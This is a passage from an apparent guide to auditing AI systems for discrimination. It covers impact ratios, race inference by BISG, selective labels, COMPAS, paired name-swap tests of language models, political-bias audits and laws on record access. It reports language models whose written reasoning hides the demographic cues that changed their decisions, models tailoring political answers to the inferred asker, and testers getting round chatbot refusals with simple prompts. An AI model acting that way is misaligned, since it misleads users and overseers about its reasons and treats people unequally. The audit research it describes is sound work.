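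Whether the split clears the tool depends on why so few members of group B applied to Y. If they live far away or lack a qualification that Y needs, the tool didn't cause the gap. But the same developer's software may also determine who sees Y's vacancies, as Facebook's algorithm did with the mechanic's job that it showed almost entirely to men. In that case, the split removes the disparity that the accuser is complaining about and shifts the accusation from the screening tool to the advertising.

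Splitting by something the tool itself produced is worse. If the tool advances everyone who scores above 70, people with the same score always get the same result, whatever their group. A developer who compares only applicants with equal scores will therefore find no disparity, however unfair the scores are. Splitting by managers' past ratings has a similar problem if the ratings are biased.

A split also leaves less data in each part, so a real gap can be missed. Suppose employer Y had advanced only four of its 20 applicants from group B, half the rate for group A. The $z$ for Y would be about 1.8, which is not significant. An investigator can compare the groups within each employer and then add up the results, because a shortfall too small to detect at any single employer may be clear in the total. In the table, if each employer had advanced group B at the same rate as group A, 84 members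 of group B would have advanced ($380 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 0.4$), which is the number that did.

Pooling can also hide a gap. If one employer advances 40% of group A and 20% of group B, another does the reverse, and each group's applicants are split evenly between the two employers, the pooled impact ratio is 1.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found hidden gaps in about 4 million real applications that the developer pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current employees from other people by how they played, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures that also showed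 no cause for concern.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. If Black applicants had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, they would have received 11,513 more recommendations. The developer had tried to remove bias from every model, and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race.

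Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance. Before correcting for this, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The lower figure comes from a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5%. The finding is therefore unlikely to result from repeated testing, but it doesn't show that the employers broke the law. The models might predict job performance well enough to justify the gap, and the team had no data to check this.

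Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's worked example for its compulsory audits appears to merge a developer's data from all its clients. An employer could therefore publish a good ratio for a tool that works badly for group B in the job the employer is filling.

### Inferring missing group labels

Records often lack the trait at issue, such as age in *Mobley v. Workday*. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had not reported their race. US lenders generally may not require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, though the law forbids lenders to discriminate by race. Under the hiring guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer has failed to collect data and a group is under-represented in the job.

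US regulators and researchers often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data. Write $a_r$ for the share of people with a given surname who belong to racial group $r$, and $b_r$ for the share of that group's whole population that lives in a given area. Someone with that surname who lives in that area belongs to group $r$ with probability

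$$\frac{a_r\,b_r}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k},$$

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and the area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. The probability that the person is Black is then $0.4 \times 0.02$ divided by $0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.005$, or 73%.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. Relatives who live near each other break this assumption. So do broad census categories such as "Asian", which covers people of Indian, Chinese and Korean descent with different surnames and neighbourhoods.

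An investigator can use the probabilities in two ways. Thresholding assigns each person to a group if the probability passes a cut-off. Weighting counts the person above as 73% of a Black applicant and 27% of a white one. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, used imaginary neighbourhoods to explain why both can give the wrong gap. In this variation on their example, a lender's records contain addresses but not race:

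| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 63 of 70 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 84 of 100 |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 12 of 30 (40%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 26 of 100 |
| Both together | 75 of 100 (75%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 110 of 200 |

The true gap is 40 percentage points, but the investigator sees only the last column and the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. Thresholding labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poorer one as group B. This gives approval rates of 84% and 26%, a gap of 58 points, because it counts the approvals of group B members in the richer neighbourhood as group A's. Weighting gives 66.6% and 43.4%, a gap of 23 points, because it assumes neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their race, when group A's approval rate was 20 points higher in each neighbourhood.

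The direction of the error depends on the lender. If the lender had favoured group B applicants over their group A neighbours, weighting would have overstated the gap. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage records that included applicants' race. As in the table, when they estimated race from location alone, thresholding overstated the gaps and weighting understated them. A stricter cut-off made the overstatement worse, and the strictest left 63% of applicants without a label.

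The US consumer-finance regulator relied on BISG in a case that led to a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company, and critics argued that the method exaggerated the disparity. BISG can also understate a disparity. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested it on North Carolina's voter file, in which people report their own race. The share of voters registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between White and Black voters, but weighting by BISG gave a gap of 24.1 points.

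The method can err in different directions for different groups in the same data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for drivers of their age and sex in their ZIP code. They estimated race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and gave each voter the most probable label. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by estimated race. For Hispanic voters, the estimated labels slightly understated the gap.

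The software labelled 32% of Black voters as white, which on its own would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. But its mistakes also depended on where people lived, as did premiums, so the labels partly measured neighbourhood, which pushed the estimate the other way. Xin and colleagues describe the software's accuracy for Black voters as relatively high because 74% of the people it labelled Black were Black, but that figure is little help in judging whether the estimated gap is right.

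More data won't solve this, because the main error in BISG is probably bias, not random variation, according to *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024). An estimate from millions of records can therefore have a narrow margin of error and still be far off. If addresses are the only evidence of group membership, the lender's records above fit any true gap from 82 points in group A's favour to 2 points in group B's favour, depending on which neighbours got the loans.

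McCartan and colleagues offer a partial solution that assumes surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Their method raised their estimate of the party gap to 48.5 points. The assumption would fail for a tool that had learned to give some names on CVs lower scores.

In an audit of an algorithm, weighting measures the disparity correctly in a large enough sample if the race probabilities take account of every input the algorithm uses. This works because two people with identical inputs get identical decisions, whatever their race. The investigator needs the full list of inputs and each person's values for them, which the developer or deployer usually holds, and reliable data on how those inputs vary by race.

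### Outcomes known only for approved people

Some measures depend on what people later did, and records of this are also incomplete. A lender, for example, learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. Researchers call such outcomes "selective labels".

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and 600 in each group would repay. The lender approves 500 from group A, of whom 450 repay, and 200 from group B, of whom 180 repay. In both groups, 90% of borrowers repay, so the lender's repayment records show no difference. But the lender approved 75% of the people in group A who would have repaid, and only 30% of those in group B. Its records don't show that another 420 people in group B, whom it turned down, would have repaid.

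*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that finding no disparity among accepted people does not mean there is none among all applicants. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay. Among accepted people, that rate is 100% for both groups whatever the lender does, so the check cannot detect a disparity.

A lender can try to fill in the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one method, which uses data on approved borrowers to estimate how repayment depends on the recorded inputs and then predicts repayment for rejected applicants. This assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved borrowers with the same inputs. That assumption is weak if loan officers rejected people for reasons they didn't record.

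Even equal prediction errors can distort the comparison. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the share of each group that the lender rejects, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ for the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among the people rejected. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the estimated gap in the share of people who would repay is

$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_A\,\epsilon_A - r_B\,\epsilon_B).$$

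In the example, the lender rejects 50% of group A and 80% of group B. If its predictions are 10 points too pessimistic for rejected people in both groups, they lower group A's estimated repayment rate by 5 points and group B's by 8. Because the lender rejects more of group B, the same error makes group B look 3 points less likely to repay than group A, although there is no true difference.

The most reliable remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the people the model would reject. The lender loses money when any of them don't repay, and an outside accuser can't make the lender run such a test. The equivalent in fraud detection is cheaper. DWP compares its benefit-fraud model with random checks, and enough similar checks could show how much fraud the model misses in each group.

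### COMPAS and the impossibility result

Complete records don't settle an argument about which measure to use. In the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, both sides used the same data from Broward County. These are ProPublica's counts, in which a "high" score means any score that Northpointe classed as medium or high risk:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
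| High score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend. Of these, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had a high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Northpointe looked at defendants who had high scores. Of these, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) reoffended. Both calculations are correct, and both totals include the 805 Black and 349 white defendants who had high scores but did not reoffend.

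Chouldechova's identity implies that Northpointe could have equalised the error rates only by giving up predictive parity. Suppose a tool gives high scores to 60% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups. At Broward County's reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, 68% of high-scoring Black defendants would reoffend, compared with only 56% of high-scoring white defendants.

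The impossibility result is that if two groups have different base rates, no useful tool can have equal true-positive rates, equal false-positive rates and predictive parity unless it never gives a high score to someone who won't reoffend. This doesn't excuse any particular gap, since COMPAS could have had a smaller difference in false-positive rates in return for a larger difference in another of these measures.

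The relevant measure depends on the complaint. A defendant who got a high risk score but did not reoffend has reason to care about false positives, while a judge who reads the scores needs them to mean the same for everyone. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses several measures, including the impact ratio and the gap in true-positive rates. Using several is more informative than using one, but it also gives each side more results to choose from. An expert is harder to accuse of picking the result if they name the measure, and the harm it represents, before opening the records.

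## Testing a system from outside

Outcome records usually belong to the accused organisation. An accuser who can't get them may still be able to run a paired test, which gives the system pairs of inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership. A consistent difference in the outputs must then come from how the system responds to that signal.

### How a paired test works

Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious CVs with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same design to 14 language models.

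The study used applicants' names to signal race. For each of about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs, it used four pairs of applicant profiles, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Every model received the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

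A name can also suggest a person's income, education or citizenship. If the white names on a list sound richer than the Black names, the test partly measures the effect of class. Using many names at least limits the influence of any single one. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 different full names for each group and put each name on no more than 12 CVs.

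Researchers can test whether deleting names is enough to hide an applicant's group by leaving other signals in the CV. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 models on anonymised CVs that contain cultural markers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to nameless CVs, and models favoured the historically Black colleges. This preference shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated data, so race, rather than the colleges' reputations, probably explains much of it.

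Language models can answer the same question differently each time. An investigator can repeat each input or, as Gao and colleagues did, set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. A zero temperature makes the test easier to reproduce, but the deployed system may use another setting.

The test also needs a control, because any change to a CV might change the answer. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs that had names with a nameless copy. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. One Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either name than with none. Comparing only men's names with women's names could have missed both effects.

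To measure the gap, write $b$ for the number of pairs in which only the white-named profile gets a "yes", $c$ for the number in which only the Black-named profile does, and $N$ for the number of all pairs. The gap in callback rates is $(b-c)/N$. Pairs in which both profiles get the same answer don't help to show a direction, so the usual significance test, McNemar's, leaves them out:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

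For GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443. The gap was therefore 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, and $\chi^2$ was about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

The overall gap can be small even when many individual decisions change. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, but its two answers differed in 15% of pairs, and most of these differences cancelled out. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race. A control that swaps one white name for another would show how often the decision changes when race stays the same.

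If none of the 14 models is biased, testing each at the 5% significance level gives roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.36%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast had significant gaps before the correction but not after.

### How a paired test differs from outcome records

A paired test, unlike outcome records, rules out differences in qualifications or in the jobs people applied for. But it can't show how many real applicants lost an interview, because investigators choose the CVs, and the gap they measure between groups depends on how many of those CVs are borderline. When Karvonen and Marks told Claude 4 Sonnet to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it rejected nearly everyone, leaving almost no room for a gap, so they had to use an older version for that part of the experiment.

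The same percentage-point gap can also matter more or less depending on the overall callback rate. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back about 9.7% of white-named applicants and 6.5% of Black-named ones, a gap of 3.2 points and an impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) of 0.67. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 56.8% of the other, the gap is still 3.2 points but the ratio is 0.95.

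Name-swap tests also miss bias from proxies, and they don't apply to tools that use no names, such as the pymetrics games. A developer who reports that a name-swap test found no bias has answered only part of an accusation based on outcomes.

### Language models that screen CVs

Early tests of language models seemed to confirm the pattern found in human recruiters. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a preference for white-associated names in three embedding models. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job advert. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases.

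Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the opposite direction. They changed the names on 111 real IT CVs, gave them to chat models, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open-source models had racial gaps below two points. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture to the prompt. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever the added context produced a gap, the gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

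The two studies tested different kinds of model on different tasks, so their results are compatible. But Karvonen and Marks also found that a single model's results could change greatly with its instructions. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% brought it back. Meta's description praises diversity, which might explain the direction of the gap, but deleting those phrases made little difference.

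The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, and race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. An employer therefore cannot rule out racial bias by reading a model's explanations and finding nothing suspicious.

Gao and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, but the models still differed in which groups they favoured. GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white names and the only one that significantly favoured men. The 13 later models either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant racial gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap by race or gender.

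Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the gap. This is plausible, but they examined no training records, and one model is weak evidence about a whole generation. The results do show that an accuser can't rely on a test of GPT-3.5 to describe a tool built on a later model. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, and by October OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, had newer ones in use.

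The result also depends on what the investigator asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, all five models gave the male versions average salaries that were 1.0% to 2.8% higher. A model could therefore invite women to interview more often and still suggest lower pay for them.

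Part of that salary gap came from wording. The female versions contained phrases such as "people manager", and the male versions contained phrases such as "technical lead". The team also tested 300 CVs whose male and female versions had the same wording and differed only in name, title and pronouns. These differences raised the male estimate in three of four models in the role of the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four in the role of the senior expert. Where the team could detect an effect from name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

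Better job information may reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks generally gave their models no detailed job description. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) provided a clear one and found little or no average difference between groups, though it also used different models and names. The same CV could still get very different scores depending on the name. The model Nemotron gave an orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's. When the researchers asked models to invent names for people in various jobs, the names followed strong gender stereotypes. Stereotypes in a model's writing are therefore poor evidence of how it will score applicants.

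### Political slant

Investigators can test for political slant in a similar way, by varying the political side instead of the protected attribute, but the inputs are harder to match. Two CVs can be identical apart from the name, but defending a Republican health policy requires different arguments from defending a Democratic one, and the evidence may be stronger for one of them. The investigator therefore has to decide what would count as equal treatment.

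OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from angry liberal to angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Angry liberal questions drew more biased answers than angry conservative ones.

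OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The responses counted include answers about recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reported results from 1,350 pairs of prompts that made requests from opposing political sides. A grading model checked whether the two answers in each pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

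The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. Anthropic checked a sample of its grades against GPT-5's, and the two agreed 92% of the time, so the grader probably didn't skew the result much by favouring itself. The difference in system prompts, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, is a bigger concern. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which included guidance on even-handedness. GPT-5 had none, which may explain part of its lower score, though Gemini had none either and came first.

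Independent tests have produced less flattering results. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

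Anthropic replied that Claude normally has more room to add context. The word limit probably makes one-sided answers more likely, but Gemini presented both sides within the same limit.

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped names, including those of politicians, in otherwise controlled texts, a design closer to that of a CV test. Across 1.9 billion data points, models treated left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones.

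### How the questioner affects the result

The result of a political test can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 opinion-survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, a smaller change, partly because the share had less room to rise.

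The left lean towards an anonymous asker is therefore real, but a conservative user may not see the same lean. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models a political questionnaire in 300 configurations. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the result also shifted with changes to the instructions, language and answer format.

Refusals can create a gap even when the answers are balanced. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. In 22.3% of pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other. Leaving out refusals and rejected premises substantially reduced its bias score. An investigator should report the score both with and without these responses, since a one-sided refusal is also unequal treatment.

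### What counts as neutral

Developers and their critics often have different standards in mind, and each standard needs its own test:

| Standard | Test | How a model can pass and still seem slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal help for both sides | Ask it to argue each side | It takes one side when a user asks a direct question |
| Both sides in every answer | Ask direct policy questions | It makes a case for something that few people defend |
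| No political recommendations | Ask whom to vote for | It suggests issues or sources that favour one party |
| Accuracy | Ask questions with known answers | It leaves out facts that help one side |

In research that Schaul describes, 10,000 Americans judged chatbots' answers and preferred neutral ones, even to those that matched their own party's position. But in the Post's test, Gemini gave both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Many scholars argue that a middle position is itself political and tends to help the stronger side.

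OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible and let users personalise it, since people disagree about what "neutral" means. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI's bias test doesn't measure the objectivity the company promises. Most of the five faults it checks for do concern how the model talks to a user, and a model could avoid all five and still get facts wrong. Testing for these faults is reasonable, but "less biased" is too broad a description of a model that scores better.

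### The US order on ideological bias

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, 23 July 2025) directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". One of its examples is in effect a paired test, in which a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races.

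The order's neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A paired test measures a model's answers, which is not enough to prove intent. Arya, for example, leans left although its maker wanted a conservative model. A company can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or test results.

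The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired political prompts. A reseller may have to disclose any filters or instructions it has added.

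The legal-policy site Lawfare objects that companies can evaluate themselves and that the new rules largely don't cover existing contracts. Others worry about political pressure. The New Republic cites the demand letters that Missouri's attorney general sent to four technology companies in July 2025 because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A paired test can't settle that complaint because the presidents have different records, so there is no matched input to compare.

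### When a developer says the test used the wrong settings

Developers usually respond to an outside test by saying that it did not match the product people use. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in US elections, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. It used each company's API, which other businesses use to build products on a model. It let the models search the web and asked about each of 479 contests three times.

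*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that, among answers naming a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 97% and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) wrongly gives 92% as the share of all Grok's answers. Grok refused 375 times out of 1,437 and GPT 313 times. Across all answers, including refusals, GPT chose a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok chose a Republican 66% of the time.

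OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which refused the same question. Tapan Parikh, the professor who leads Convovo, replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals in the consumer apps and that the recommendations were then largely the same (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). OpenAI has a good point about ordinary ChatGPT users, most of whom won't try to get around a refusal. Its objection is weaker for a product that another company has built on the API, because the API is closer to that product than ChatGPT is.

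Test settings affect the results. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 contests. Because Convovo made both changes at once, this comparison can't show which of them caused the refusals. Testers also may not know all the settings. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), the researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests.

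But a more realistic test can also reveal more bias. The models in Karvonen and Marks's study looked fair until the prompt resembled a real employer's. A developer who calls a test unrealistic should therefore say which setting differs from real use and show the result with that setting corrected. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the Washington Post's findings. Such a reply is more convincing if the company publishes the model version, settings and answers from its own attempt.

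An auditor can prepare for this reply by logging, from the start, the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the temperature, whether search or written reasoning was on, and every raw answer, including refusals. A general name such as "ChatGPT" is not enough, because the company can replace the model behind it. Repeating some of the pairs later helps reveal changes the company has not announced.

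The auditor should then copy the deployed system as closely as possible. For a hiring tool, this means using the employer's real job description, scoring instructions and cut-off. If some settings are unknown, the auditor can test several plausible ones. A gap that appears under all of them is hard to dismiss as an artifact of the test. If it appears under only one, it supports a narrower accusation.

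The best solution is access to the system itself. The deployer could run the auditor's pairs through a copy of the live system that makes no real decisions, and let the auditor check the settings. If the deployer refuses, the auditor may still be able to test the underlying model, but should say that the test left out the instructions and filters that the accused product adds.

A website's terms of service may also ban fake accounts or automated queries, both of which a paired test often needs. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles, a US federal court concluded that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the main federal computer-fraud law. The website can still close the account or sue for breach of contract. An auditor should therefore read the terms first and ask for written permission if they forbid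 the test. Auditors should also avoid sending fictitious applications to employers who would spend time on them.

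## Which records exist, who holds them and how to obtain them

To explain a disparity found by an outside test, an investigator needs the developer's records of how the system was built and the deployer's records of how it was used. Usually no single organisation holds all of these, and the records outsiders can obtain most easily tend to be the least informative.

### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
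|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Which people, places and years the model learned from | Data supplier and developer |
| Sampling and filtering rules | Whether a cleaning step removed more of one group | Data supplier and developer |
| Label definitions and annotator instructions | What the model learned to predict, and how people judged it | Developer or its labelling contractor |
| Model versions and change logs | Which model made a decision, and what changed before a gap appeared | Developer |
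| System prompts | What hidden instructions a language model received | Developer and deployer |
| Thresholds and customer settings | Whether a gap comes from the cut-off instead of the scores | Deployer |
| Decision logs | Each person's inputs, score and result | Deployer, often on the developer's servers |
| Earlier bias tests | Whether anyone knew of a gap, and when | Whoever ordered the test |

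Label records are often more useful than a list of data sources for finding the cause of a bias. Suppose a developer pays annotators to grade old CVs and tells them to treat a gap in employment as a sign of unreliability. The model will then learn to mark down people who took time off to look after children, most of whom are women. An investigator could find the cause in the annotators' instructions, but the list of sources would show only that the developer used CVs.

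Some records are useful only in combination. Suppose a tool assesses equal numbers of applicants in each half of a year and advances 40% of group A and 32% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. The developer's change log shows that a new version went live on 1 July. The decision logs show that group B's rate was 38% before that date and 26% afterwards, while group A's stayed at 40%. The ratio therefore fell from 0.95 to 0.65 when the version changed.

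The mix of applicants may also have changed in July. To check, the investigator can run both versions on the same applications, if the developer has kept the old version.

### How one tool's records end up in four places

Suppose a hospital group uses software to rank applicants for office jobs, and applicants over fifty do badly. The records might be divided like this:

- A data supplier sold the developer the CVs on which it trained the model. The supplier knows that most of them came from a website for recent graduates.
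- The developer deleted CVs longer than two pages, which removed many long careers. It trained the model to predict who would be promoted within three years.
- The hospital group set the cut-off at 80 out of 100 and switched on a preference for recent qualifications.
- An auditor calculated impact ratios by race and sex to meet New York City's law, which doesn't cover age.

Any of the choices made by the first three organisations could have caused the disparity, but none of the four can see all of those choices. The supplier doesn't know what the developer deleted, and the hospital may never have asked what the model predicts, so each can truthfully say that its own files don't explain the disparity.

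If the developer built its tool on another company's language model, that company is a fifth record holder, and the developer may know little about the model's training data.

The hospital's access to the developer's records depends largely on their contract, and many such contracts favour the developer. According to National Law Review, 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, often at the level of the monthly fee, and only 17% guarantee that their product complies with regulations. A deployer that wants to be able to answer an accusation should therefore negotiate access to the records before buying the tool.

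### How much developers disclose

Major developers of language models keep their data sources and training processes secret for commercial reasons, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews 95 publications on where such models' training data comes from and how to trace it.

Their search for publications ended in March 2025, but disclosure does not seem to have improved since. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores large AI developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though new criteria and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

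Hohensinner and colleagues argue that provenance records could help investigators tell whether a model inherited a bias from its data or acquired it through its architecture or training. Investigators would need access to both the data and the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

Full access would still leave practical problems. A model's parameters don't record which training examples shaped them. Developers may also edit a dataset and lose the earlier version. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains as many as 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), too many for anyone to read through in search of a bias's cause. When a developer trains its model on another model's output, the new model can pick up biases from data that the developer has never seen.

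### Who may see what

Several laws now give someone a right to see records, or require an organisation to keep them:

| Law | Who may see the records | What they get | Date | Help in tracing a disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone | A high-level summary of training datasets | In force since 1 January 2026, under appeal | Little |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Anyone | Main datasets and most-used websites | Applies to new models since 2 August 2025 | Little |
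| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulators and equality bodies | Data origins, labelling, design choices and tests | Originally 2 August 2026, postponement proposed | A lot |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Deployers, and people who get an adverse decision | Categories of data, and the tool's name and version | 1 January 2027 | Some |
| California's employment rules | Courts and the state's civil-rights agency, on demand | Applicants' data, results and customisation data | In force since 1 October 2025 | A lot, if someone can demand them |
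| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | The person assessed | Their own data and an explanation of the result | In force | Some, for one person |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The applicant, if the courts accept a new argument | Their own file and its sources | Undecided in *Kistler v. Eightfold* | Some, for one person |

### Public summaries of training data

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to describe their training data online. According to a court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), they must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the types of labels, the collection period, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data.

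The summary can leave out the details that matter most for tracing a disparity. In the hospital example, a developer could probably write that it had "removed low-quality documents" without mentioning the two-page limit or how many older people's CVs that limit removed. It could also name the type of label without publishing the annotators' instructions. The law may not even cover the hospital's tool, because software that only ranks people isn't obviously generative, and employers, not the public, buy it.

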